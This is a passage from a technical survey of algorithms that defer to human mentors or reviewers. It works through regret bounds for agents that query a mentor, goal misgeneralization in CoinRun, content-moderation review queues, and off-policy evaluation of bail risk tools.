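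1. Draw a policy with probability proportional to its weight, and note the action it recommends.
2. Among the remembered cases in which the mentor took that same action, find the one closest to the current situation. If it is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does and store the case.
3. Otherwise take the recommended action.
4. In a small random share of rounds, query the mentor whether or not the situation is familiar, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.

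Step 2 ignores remembered cases in which the mentor took a different action from the one the agent is about to take. A situation almost identical to a stored one therefore still counts as unfamiliar if the agent has never seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation.

The random checks in step 4 limit the number of rounds, M, in which the agent departs from the mentor. The distance test limits the extra risk of each departure to Lε, so the total extra risk is at most LεM. To bound the regret in logarithms, Plaut and colleagues divide this total by the smallest payoff that any action can have. The logarithmic bound therefore requires that no action is certain to be fatal, but the bound on the sum of the risks allows such actions.

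With n features describing each situation and a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm sets ε to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, and the bounds have the order

$$\text{total extra risk: } L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{queries: } T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + D^n\right),$$

where D is the largest distance between any two situations in the run.

The simplest case has one feature, L = 1, d = 1 and uniformly random situations. If the unstated constants are 1, the agent needs random checks in about 3% of rounds over a million rounds, and the total extra risk can still be as high as 0.47. Over 10^12 rounds, the checks fall to 0.1% of rounds and the upper limit on the risk falls to about 0.03.

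More features make this far worse, because the memory has to cover the space of situations. At a spacing of 0.001, one feature takes about 1,000 stored cases and ten features take 10^30. Over a million rounds with ten features, the leading factor in the query bound is more than half the number of rounds, and it does not fall to 1% of rounds until T reaches 10^44. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest an initial set of recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

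### Reward as well as survival

If survival is the only requirement, an agent can often meet it by doing nothing useful. The 2026 result covers Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and each pair of state and action has a reward between 0 and 1. There may be infinitely many states, some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent.

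Plaut and colleagues again compare the agent with the mentor, but now let the two run separately from the same start, which gives policy regret. If the agent falls into a trap on its first move and the mentor avoids it, the agent's regret is T − 1, so policy regret closes the loophole in external regret.

The algorithm doesn't change, and because it never uses payoffs, a single run satisfies the survival bound for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. The proof uses payoffs that capture the chance of moving into worse states than the mentor would have reached. If the total risk of such a move is at most R, and the move lowers reward by at most 1 in every later round, the agent loses at most about TR over T rounds. Worse actions within the states it does reach add at most another R. For example, a total risk of 0.02 over 10,000 rounds limits the loss of reward to about 200.

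According to Plaut and colleagues, this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world with irreversible mistakes. The smoothness condition now applies to the world itself. A deterministic machine with a vast number of states isn't smooth, and the guarantee then requires a finite Littlestone dimension. The algorithm also needs to observe the full state, measure distances exactly and work through a very long list of policies. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

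### Agents that model the mentor

The agents in two earlier constructions keep a set of hypotheses about the mentor and ask the mentor when the plausible hypotheses disagree, so they don't need a measure of similarity.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the agent tries to act with the same probabilities as a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.3. It queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

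The world never resets, and the demonstrator may act at random. The only requirement on the demonstrator is that the agent's list of models, which may be infinite, includes the true one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent queries the demonstrator tends to zero, and that events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the agent in control. Unlike most regret bounds, these results do not require a limit on how bad an event may be.

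The paper illustrates the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator has 3^12 models to consider, about half a million. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it needed 487 queries on average, and no client ever quit. The theorem doesn't explain this success. With equal prior weights on the models, it limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps, because each probability is at most 1. The bound on bad events is similarly loose unless the demonstrator would never cause the event. In that case, the imitator won't cause it either unless it wrongly drops the true model, which has a chance of about five in a billion.

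Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. Its regret is measured against the optimal policy. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value and must have at least a small probability, ε, of taking the best action in each state. If every action is safe, an advisor who picks at random meets both conditions.

The agent has N hypotheses, each a guess about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. From time to time, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it lets the advisor decide. In the two-action example, neither A nor B passes the check at the start, so the agent defers to the advisor. The advisor takes the safe action,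 which rules out one of the two worlds, and the agent can then continue alone.

With a discount factor γ, the agent in effect plans over 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. The bound also grows steeply with N. If there are 100 hypotheses and ten actions, ε is 0.1, and non-fatal errors lose little reward, the horizon must exceed about 2 × 10^14 rounds before the bound is lower than the total reward available. This calculation assumes that the bound's unstated constant is 1.

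The theorem assumes that the true world and advisor are among the agent's hypotheses, and it guarantees nothing if they aren't. Kosoy has made this point about a related bound, which guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the agent to model. Such an agent might be able to do catastrophic damage without being capable enough to know that it shouldn't. Cohen and colleagues call the same assumption a main weakness of their result and say that it is infeasible in many contexts.

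Plaut and colleagues avoid hypotheses about the world but assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class. If it doesn't, the distance test still limits the extra risk from each departure, but the number of departures may grow in proportion to T. For example, if the best policy in the class departs from the mentor in 1% of a million rounds, with L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit on total extra risk is about 10. That limit is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

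### Asking for help in CoinRun

All these agents need to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used it to show how an agent can learn the wrong goal. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learns to run to the right. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent may run straight past it.

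In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help fixes this. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 random-coin levels with each method for deciding when to ask, and took the mentor's action whenever it asked. It didn't learn from the mentor's actions, so the experiment is about when to ask.

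Five of the rules triggered a request when the agent was unsure what to do next, as measured by the probabilities or scores of its possible actions. All five did better than no help and did not differ significantly from each other, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Two other rules, which used an anomaly detector on either the screen or the agent's internal features, did better than these five. Asking at random times clearly beat the first five rules at the same rate of requests, and roughly matched the anomaly detectors.

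To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels, which a real deployment wouldn't allow. Both far outperformed every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. Under the rule that took the screen as input, the agent asked the mentor in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Under the rule that took only the agent's internal features as input, the agent asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This rule had learned to make the agent ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

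This is a problem for the distance test, because a level with the coin in the middle would look much like the training levels when measured in such features, and the agent would carry on without asking. Local generalization requires an encoding in which nearby situations carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only size places the two spots close together even though their risks are very different.

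Other researchers have tested related ideas in settings where representations may be better or mistakes less final. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on question-answering data. It used text embeddings, which represent passages as points in space, and a parameter that controls how readily it guesses. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie et al. (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid irreversible states and to request help if they entered one, though help at that stage is useful only if a person can still undo the damage.

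### When the mentor falls short

Zero regret means only that the agent is as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe per round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and so does an agent that copies them perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that lacks one.

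Occasional slips cause a different problem, because the algorithm treats every answer as the mentor's fixed policy. A wrong answer stays in memory and counts as evidence that the action is safe in similar cases. If the mentor slips once in 1,000 answers and the memory holds 10,000 cases, about ten cases will be wrong, and the distance test won't protect the agent near them. Kosoy's agent relies even more on its advisor. If the advisor takes a dangerous action once and no harm follows, the agent discards every hypothesis in which that action was dangerous. Slips are also common in practice. In the *Q-OIL* study, robot operators often gave corrections no better than the robot's own action.

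The theorems also assume that the mentor has time for every question and answers before the agent has to act. A team of reviewers with a long queue can't promise this, and a car can't stop in the middle of a junction to wait for advice. If the situation changes while the agent waits, the answer applies to the old situation. By local generalization, following it then adds a risk of up to L times the distance between the old situation and the new one. With L = 1 and 2,000 such answers, a drift of 0.0001 each time adds a total risk of up to 0.2. Whatever the agent does while it waits also carries a risk, so a deployment needs a holding action that is safe without advice, such as stopping before the junction.

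The mentor may also be least reliable where the agent needs help most. The distance test sends the mentor situations unlike those they have already answered, some of which may also be new to the mentor. Suppose the mentor's risk of a fatal error is negligible in familiar situations and 1 in 1,000 in each unfamiliar one. After 500 unfamiliar situations, the chance of survival is about 61%. Regret in the survival model is still zero, because the model compares the agent with a mentor facing the same 500 situations. The CoinRun experiment doesn't test this case, since its mentor had trained on the kind of level that confused the agent.

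## Content moderation with a queue for human review

A large social platform gets far too many posts for people to check them all. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's spring 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts per reviewer per month. Platforms therefore let a classifier decide most cases. When a post arrives, the classifier keeps or removes it, and the system decides whether to put it in a queue for human review. A reviewer who reaches the post can reverse the classifier's decision, and the reviewer's judgment becomes a training label. Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for the problem of deciding which cases to hand to people.

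The classifier gets selective feedback, because it learns only from the posts that the system sent to review. Court records have a similar gap, because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### A mistake that no label corrects

Platforms typically use fixed thresholds to choose which posts to review. Suppose a system keeps posts whose estimated chance of harm is under 20%, removes those over 80%, and sends the rest to reviewers. For each new kind of post, reviewers check the first five to give the system an initial estimate.

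If 30% of these posts are harmful, the system should keep sending them for review, but there is a 17% chance that the first five are all harmless. In that case, the system estimates the harm at zero and leaves up every later post of this kind without review, so it gets no new labels that could change the estimate. About 3,000 of the next 10,000 posts are harmful and stay up, while the platform's records show five reviews and no errors.

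Random checks fix this with a modest amount of extra review. If the system sends a random 1% of posts to reviewers whatever the estimate, about ten extra labels, gathered over about 1,000 posts, will typically bring the estimate back to 20%. The mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues makes random checks for the same reason.

### What a few perfect reviews buy

Suppose first that reviews are immediate and always right. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies an agent that makes T decisions and may ask k times which action is best before it acts. If the agent also has full feedback on all its other decisions, the lowest achievable regret is of order

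$$\min\left(\sqrt{T},\; \frac{T}{k}\right).$$

With T = 10,000 and k = 1,000, √T is 100 and T/k is 10. Queries start to improve the rate once there are more than √T of them.

A tenfold reduction is surprising, because asking about a random 10% of posts prevents only 10% of the agent's errors. The explanation is that the agent can also learn faster. Let q = k/T be the chance of a query, and suppose that exactly one action is right in each case. If exponential weights would make L errors without help, the agent makes (1 − q)L on average. A standard bound limits L to $(\eta L^* + \ln N)/(1 - e^{-\eta})$, where L* is the number of errors by the best of N policies. At a learning rate of η = 2q, the factor multiplying L* is about 1 + q, and the saving from queries cancels the excess. The regret is then at most about

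$$\frac{T \ln N}{2k}.$$

For 100 policies this is about 23 extra errors, compared with 152 without queries. The learning rate rises from 0.061 to 0.2, so the agent reacts about three times as strongly to each error. The queries compensate when an error was due only to chance.

A platform doesn't have full feedback on the posts it leaves unreviewed. If the queries are the only source of labels, the agent has to weight each label by T/k to account for the posts it didn't ask about, much as Exp4 does with its estimated losses. The same argument then gives a bound of T² ln N/(2k²), or about 230 extra errors, ten times the figure with full feedback. With 100 queries instead of 1,000, the agent does better with a smaller learning rate, but its bound is still about 3,000 extra errors, nearly a third of all decisions.

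### Reviews that wait in a queue

In the model of Lykouris and Weng, a review can arrive too late to matter. Time runs in short periods, and at most one post arrives in each. A post has one of K types, which the system can observe, and a lifetime of ℓ periods during which people see it. It also has a cost c for each period it stays up, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is benign. Only a reviewer can observe this cost. The system makes three decisions in each period:

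1. *Classification.* Keep or remove the new post.
2. *Admission.* Decide whether it joins the review queue.
3. *Scheduling.* Choose which waiting post the reviewers take next. They finish it within the period with a probability that depends on how many reviewers are working and how long that type takes.

Suppose that the system already knows how costs are distributed within each type. It then removes a type if its average cost is positive, and will still be wrong about some individual posts. For a post of type k, the expected loss per period without review is

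$$r_k = \min\left(\mathbb{E}[c^+],\; \mathbb{E}[c^-]\right),$$

where c⁺ is the harm done by keeping a harmful post and c⁻ is the value lost by removing a benign one. A review can save up to r_k for every remaining period of the post's lifetime.

The usual thresholds depend only on a type's average cost, and borderline types go to reviewers. Consider a type whose posts cost 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Its average is zero, but a review saves only 0.05 per period. A second type costs 3 with probability 20% and −2 otherwise. Its average is −1, far from the border, yet a review saves 0.6 per period, twelve times as much.

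The algorithm that Lykouris and Weng propose, BACID, admits a post of type k if

$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \;\ge\; Q_k(t),$$

where Q_k(t) is the number of posts of that type already waiting and β is a constant. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, scaled by β. The right side stands for the delay that one more post imposes on others. As the queue grows, a post needs a stronger case to join it. For scheduling, BACID multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle it, picks the type with the highest product and takes its oldest post.

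The comparator is an idealised planner who knows the arrival rates and staffing in advance and whose admitted posts are reviewed immediately. The planner's only constraint is a capacity limit that must hold over windows of at most w periods. If workloads varied and the window covered the whole record, the planner could use reviewers who start work in December for posts that disappeared in June, and would show no loss even when no real system could review anything in time.

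Two kinds of loss make up the regret. Compared with the planner, BACID loses at most w/β more per period on posts that it doesn't admit. Posts that it does admit lose value while they wait, but the admission rule limits the queue and so limits this loss too. If no type has an average absolute cost above r_max, and ℓ is the longest lifetime, the average regret per period is at most

$$\frac{w}{\beta} + r_{max} K\left(\beta\, r_{max}\, \ell + 1\right).$$

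A larger $\beta$ means fewer unreviewed posts and a longer queue. Lykouris and Weng set $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{K\ell}$, which makes the bound $(w + r_{max}^2)\sqrt{K\ell} + K r_{max}$.

In a simple example, all posts are of one type, with a lifetime of 10,000 periods and a cost of 1 or −1 with equal probability, so r is 0.5. One post arrives per period, and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. With no reviews, the average loss is 5,000 per period. The planner reviews half the posts and loses 2,500. A system that sends everything to review loses at least 3,333 per period over a long run, because its queue keeps growing and reviewers end up opening posts that nobody sees any more. The bound on BACID's loss is 2,500 + 201. BACID admits a post only if no more than 50 are waiting, which keeps the wait to about 100 periods, or 1% of a lifetime. Its actual regret here is only about 25,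 because the reviewers are almost never idle and little value is lost while posts wait.

BACID's bound doesn't contain T, so running the system for longer doesn't reduce it. Part of the gap is permanent because a real system always has to wait, unlike the planner. Lykouris and Weng prove that in some settings every deterministic stationary policy has an average regret of at least √ℓ/6. BACID's gap grows with the square root of the lifetime, whereas the gap for a system that reviews nothing or everything can grow in proportion to the lifetime.

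The bound is also sensitive to w. If a period is a minute and the planner may move reviewer time around within an hour, w is 60 and the bound in the example rises to about 6,100, which is more than the loss with no reviews. An operator who knows w can choose β to suit it and lower the bound to about 1,550.

### Learning the costs at the same time

In practice the system has to learn each type's costs from the reviews. The natural approach is optimism, which estimates the benefit of a review at the top of its plausible range. A type with few labels then looks worth reviewing, and the new labels correct the estimate. This works in many bandit problems, but Lykouris and Weng construct a case where it fails.

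The platform has text posts and videos. Half the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system isn't given the figure for videos. Videos have a lifetime 96 times shorter than text posts and appear only when many text posts are already waiting for review. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video prevents less loss than reviewing a text post, so text posts always have priority. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, reviewers never see a video, so the system gets no evidence that videos are harmful and keeps them all. This happens because the optimistic estimate includes only a review's benefit for the post being reviewed, and not how the label would improve decisions about later videos.

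The learning version of the algorithm, OLBACID, adds a second queue for labels. If the system can't yet tell whether a type's average cost is positive or negative, it puts the next post of that type in this queue, and reviewers take it before anything else. The queue holds one post at a time, so learning can't use up the reviewers' capacity. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average regret is at most

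$$w\sqrt{K\ell} \;+\; \frac{K\ell}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{K}\,\ell^{3/2}}{T} \;+\; \min\left(\frac{K\ell}{\eta^2 T},\; \frac{K^2\ell^2}{T}\right).$$

Here η is the distance from zero of the average cost of the most borderline type, capped at 1, rather than a learning rate. Suppose there are ten types, a lifetime of 10,000 periods, a million periods, w = 1 and η = 0.1. The first term, 316, is the permanent loss from queueing. The second, 100, comes from errors in estimating how much a review would save. The third, about 3, comes from labels that are still in the queue when the system needs them. The last, 10, comes from remaining uncertainty about which types to remove, and it would be 1,000 if η were 0.01. The last three terms tend to zero as the system keeps running.

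This bound is useless with thousands of types because it depends on K. A third version assumes that expected costs are a linear function of a post's features and groups types that take similar time to review. Its bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of types. In the worst case, its permanent term grows as ℓ^(2/3). For a lifetime of 10,000, that is about 464, compared with 100 for the square root.

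Lykouris and Weng also ran simulations. In one with 500,000 periods, two types of post and changing conditions, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion, even when those rules could adapt to the changes. Another confirmed that optimism alone fails on the videos and that the label queue corrects this. In both, the posts were artificial and reviewers always saw their true cost.

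### A comparator that also has to queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a language model that answers users' questions with the help of experts. The model answers each question several times, and the number of matching answers is its confidence level. The system then either sends the answer or puts the question in the experts' queue. It gets no feedback on whether an answer it sent was right.

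The comparator is the best policy available to someone who knows the model's accuracy at each confidence level but has the same experts and queue. Both the learner and the comparator face queueing delays, so the permanent gap disappears and regret measures only the loss from having to learn. The best policy defers when the expected loss from an error exceeds the marginal loss from deferral, which is the expert's time plus the delay to later questions. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a deferral, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 90%. If the queue grows and a deferral becomes three times as bad, the threshold falls to 70%.

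The algorithm, KL-PBD, uses the lowest accuracy compatible with the labels so far. If it used an average that was too high by chance, as in the example of the five harmless posts, the system would stop deferring and get no more labels to correct the error. With a pessimistic estimate, the system keeps deferring and so keeps receiving labels. Suppose experts confirm every answer they see at some confidence level. In a run of 10,000 questions, the algorithm needs 109 such labels before it treats that level as 90% accurate. In a run of a million questions it needs 157, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

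With K confidence levels, regret grows as K log T if every level's accuracy is clearly on one side of the threshold, and at most roughly as √(KT) otherwise. Saketos and colleagues prove that logarithmic regret is unavoidable in the first case, so no algorithm can learn whom to trust while keeping regret bounded as T grows. In tests with 50,000 medical exam questions, they compared KL-PBD with a method that ignores the queue. Taking account of the queue made no difference when the experts cleared every question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower.

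Low regret against this comparator doesn't show that a platform has enough reviewers. If the platform dismisses half of them, the comparator gets worse along with the agent, and the regret may not change. Regret against Lykouris and Weng's planner has the same problem, because the planner has the same capacity limit. Neither regret figure can replace the total loss when a platform decides how many reviewers to employ.

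### Experts who come and go

Reviewers work in shifts, and some are better than others. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of available experts change with every case and their reliability drift. For each case, the agent picks a label or an expert. It then learns only whether that choice was correct and, if it picked an expert, what the choice cost. Regret is measured against the best fixed linear rule for scoring labels and experts, and it grows at most as T^(2/3), or as √T under a further condition on the scores.

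The rate omits a large factor of N^(3/2), where N is the total number of labels and experts. With two labels, eight experts and all other constants equal to 1, the bound exceeds the number of decisions, T, until T reaches about 35,000. The guarantee also means less when experts' accuracy changes over time, because the comparator is fixed. If a reviewer becomes less accurate during a long shift and no feature of the case records the time, the comparator, too, keeps relying on that reviewer.

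The model also assumes more feedback than a platform gets. The agent finds out whether it was right even when it decides alone, and with only two labels that amounts to full feedback. A platform gets no such signal, apart from complaints, for the posts it keeps without review. Dang and colleagues also leave out the queue, so their result covers changing reviewers while the earlier ones cover slow reviewers, and none of these theorems covers both.

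### Reviewers, rules and authors on a real platform

Except for those on varying experts, all these results assume that reviewers are always right. With 1,000 perfect queries the bound was 23 extra errors, but reviewers who err 5% of the time would add 50 wrong decisions. If the agent's only labels come from these queries, it counts each label ten times, so 50 wrong labels carry as much weight as 500 posts. When three independent reviewers each err 10% of the time, their majority decision is wrong in 2.8% of cases, but they review a third as many posts as they would separately.

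Disagreement among reviewers is a harder problem than occasional mistakes. BACID gives priority to types whose posts may or may not break the rules, because it assumes that a reviewer can determine whether each post does. Some types are uncertain because the posts are hard to classify from their features. Others are uncertain because people disagree about the rule, and in those cases a review replaces the classifier's guess with one reviewer's opinion. The algorithm can't use the labels to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty unless the platform has several people review the same posts.

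When the platform changes its rules, old labels become wrong, but the system keeps relying on them. OLBACID stops sending a type to its label queue once the type's average cost is clear, and it has no mechanism for resuming. New labels also take time. According to PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*, a trade-press article, expert reviewers train for about two months before they are fully productive, and each round of labelling adds weeks of delay. If a change reverses the right decision for 2% of posts, a platform that handles a million posts a day makes up to 20,000 extra errors daily until new labels take effect. Random checks and a limit on the age of labels would shorten this period but require more reviews when nothing has changed.

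A system may need extra reviews just when the queue is full. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an AI whose reliability drifts while its expert reviewers have a backlog. One of the paper's rules lowers the threshold for review during drift, accepting a longer queue for a time to limit the risk. But for some combinations of workload and drift, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. The only remedies then are more reviewers, fewer posts or a lower standard. A regret bound doesn't reveal this problem, because the comparator can't meet the standard with a stable queue either.

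People who post also respond to moderation. Lykouris and Weng let the number of posts of each type vary freely, but the costs within a type have a fixed distribution. People who learn that a certain format escapes review will move harmful material into it, which changes that distribution. Lykouris and Weng also use external regret, which ignores the possibility that a stricter policy would have led people to write different posts. A poster on learning to defer by the fraud-detection company Feedzai (2022) lists such adversaries among the reasons models become obsolete. It adds that human reviewers may change their behaviour in response to the system that assigns them cases.

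Finally, someone has to decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier research on learning to defer for ignoring cases in which the two errors are not equally bad, and for leaving out limits on human capacity. The ratio can change which decision is right. If 30% of a type's posts are harmful, the system should keep the type when missing a harmful post is twice as bad as a wrongful removal, but remove it when missing one is three times as bad. The switch comes at a ratio of 7 to 3. The same decisions can therefore have low regret at one ratio and high regret at another, so a platform that reports its regret should state the ratio it used.

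Measuring the classifier alone isn't enough either. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Liu and Lin, 2021) introduced metrics for the combined accuracy of model and moderators when review capacity is limited. To estimate that accuracy on live traffic, an auditor has to sample posts that nobody reviewed. In the example of the five harmless posts, a random sample of 100 later posts would contain about 30 harmful ones.

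## Bail recommendations that a judge may overrule

When a court detains a defendant before trial, no reviewer can tell what the defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this form of selective feedback the selective labels problem. It prevents a court from auditing its detentions the way a platform can audit its classifier, by having somebody read a random sample of unreviewed posts.

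Courts already use tools to advise judges on release. These tools are fixed formulas with no proved regret bound, so researchers have to estimate any shortfall from court records.

### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system that American courts use at the first hearing after an arrest. The *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from APPR, the organisation that promotes the system, reports that researchers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated it on another 500,000. Its nine factors, which exclude race and gender, are the defendant's age, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six items about past convictions, jail sentences and missed court dates.

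The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts from merging the three into one number. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a second formula to turn them into a recommendation of either a signature bond, which means release without a deposit, or cash bail. The recommendation was a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and the violence flag was "no", and cash bail otherwise.

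Suppose a 30-year-old with another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction is arrested for a violent offence that is not among the most serious. The violent offence adds two points towards the flag and the other two facts add one each, for a total of four, which is just enough for the flag. Both scores are only 3, so without the flag the recommendation would have been a signature bond.

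The judge may ignore the recommendation. Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some people pay it, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail at the request of another authority. So the unknown in the Dane County studies is what people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would have performed from the records of decisions that another policy made. A common method gives each recorded decision a weight, which is the comparator's probability of making that decision divided by the deployed system's probability of making it. If π is the comparator, μ the deployed policy and ℓ_i the loss recorded in case i, the comparator's estimated average loss is

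$$\hat{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

Exp4 divides observed losses by probabilities for the same reason.

A hypothetical court decides bail partly at random. It releases defendants who have low risk scores with probability 0.8 and those who have high scores with probability 0.4. The comparator releases everyone. The loss is the number of new arrests, and people in jail can't be arrested again.

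| Case | Score | Chance of release | Decision | New arrest | Weight | Weighted arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.8 | Released | No | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Low | 0.8 | Released | No | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Low | 0.8 | Released | Yes | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | Low | 0.8 | Released | No | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | Low | 0.8 | Detained | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | High | 0.4 | Released | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | High | 0.4 | Released | No | 2.5 | 0 |
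| 8 | High | 0.4 | Detained | – | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | High | 0.4 | Detained | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | High | 0.4 | Detained | – | 0 | 0 |

Releasing all ten people would have led to an estimated 3.75 arrests. The court detained four people and recorded two arrests, so each detention prevented an estimated 0.44 arrests on average. The court therefore did worse than the comparator of releasing everyone if a detention does more than 0.44 times as much harm as an arrest.

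Ten rows are far too few in practice, because the estimate would be 1.25 without the arrest in case 6 and 6.25 with another arrest in case 7. The method also requires the right probabilities. If a judge rather than a lottery decides who is released, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities from the file, and the judge may have noticed things that aren't recorded there. If the judge releases only the high scorers who look most reliable, cases 6 and 7 are a poor guide to cases 8 to 10, and the estimate will be too low.

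### When the deployed rule leaves nothing to chance

The PSA is deterministic. For example, it gives the violence flag to everyone with four points and to nobody with three. Suppose the imaginary court also becomes deterministic, releasing everyone with a low score and detaining everyone with a high one. The weight for releasing a person with a high score is then 1 divided by 0, and the records contain no such case to weight.

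If one of the five released people is arrested, releasing all ten would have led to at least one arrest and at most six. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the arrest rate under the comparator could still be anywhere from 10% to 60%. More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. An analyst could fit a model to the released defendants and extrapolate to the others, but many models fit the released defendants equally well and give different predictions for the rest.

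Partial identification replaces the single estimate with the range of values that fit both the data and some stated assumptions. Suppose a court uses a six-point score and detains everyone who scores 5 or 6. Of the people who score 4, 30% are arrested again. If the arrest rate changes by at most five percentage points from one score to the next, it would be between 25% and 35% for people who score 5, and between 20% and 40% for those who score 6. The records can't show whether this assumption holds for scores of 5 and 6, because the court never releases anyone with those scores.

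### Changing a rule without making it worse

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, use such ranges to look for improvements to a deterministic rule. Their comparator is the existing rule, written π̃, whose performance the records show directly. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a class of models of how people would behave under each possible decision, and keep those that agree with the recorded outcomes. Call this set M.
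2. For each candidate rule, find the model in M under which it does worst.
3. Choose the rule whose worst case is best.

With V(π, m) for the value of rule π if model m is true, the chosen rule is

$$\pi^{\text{safe}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \min_{m \in M}\; V(\pi, m).$$

The existing rule has the same value under every model in M, so its worst-case value is its actual value. If the existing rule is a candidate, the chosen rule's worst-case value is at least as good. If M also contains the true model, the chosen rule actually does at least as well as the existing rule, so its regret against that rule is zero or negative.

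In the six-point example, suppose one detention does as much harm as 0.38 arrests. Releasing a person who scores 5 leads to at most 0.35 arrests on average, so the safe rule releases them. For a person who scores 6, the worst case is 0.40 arrests, so the safe rule still detains them. If the true rate at that score is 30%, detention is a mistake, with a loss of 0.08 per person.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the safe rule falls short of the best rule by at most the average width of the ranges multiplied by the harm of one bad outcome. If a tenth of defendants score 5 and a tenth score 6, the average width over all defendants is three percentage points, so the shortfall is at most the harm of three arrests per 100 defendants. Without an assumption linking neighbouring scores, the limit would be 20 arrests per 100. In one of the paper's simulated examples, acting is better than not acting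 at every level of risk, but the existing rule acts only from level 10 upwards. The safe rule acts from level 4 and improves welfare by 2.5%, while the best rule would improve it by 4.2%.

Real records also contain sampling error. The method allows for this by enlarging M until it covers the true set of models with probability 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − α − δ, the regret against the existing rule is then at most

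$$8C\,\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi) + 14C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C is the largest absolute value of any outcome and $\mathcal{R}_n(\Pi)$ measures how well the candidate rules can fit random noise. For 1,891 cases, the number in the Dane County data, and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.56C. This would allow an average loss per case of more than half the value of the most extreme outcome. Reducing the term to 0.01C would take about 5.9 million cases. In a single county, the protection therefore comes from the method's caution about unknown outcomes, and the finite-sample theorem adds no useful number.

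### Changes that the Dane County data supported

Ben-Michael and colleagues began with the threshold for the violence flag. They assigned a loss of 1 to each flag, for the harm of any detention it causes, and varied the loss assigned to a violent offence. At 80% confidence, the safe rule raised the threshold from four points to six if the loss from a violent offence was between 1 and 11, which would remove 95% of the flags. If that loss was 11 or more, the safe rule was the existing one.

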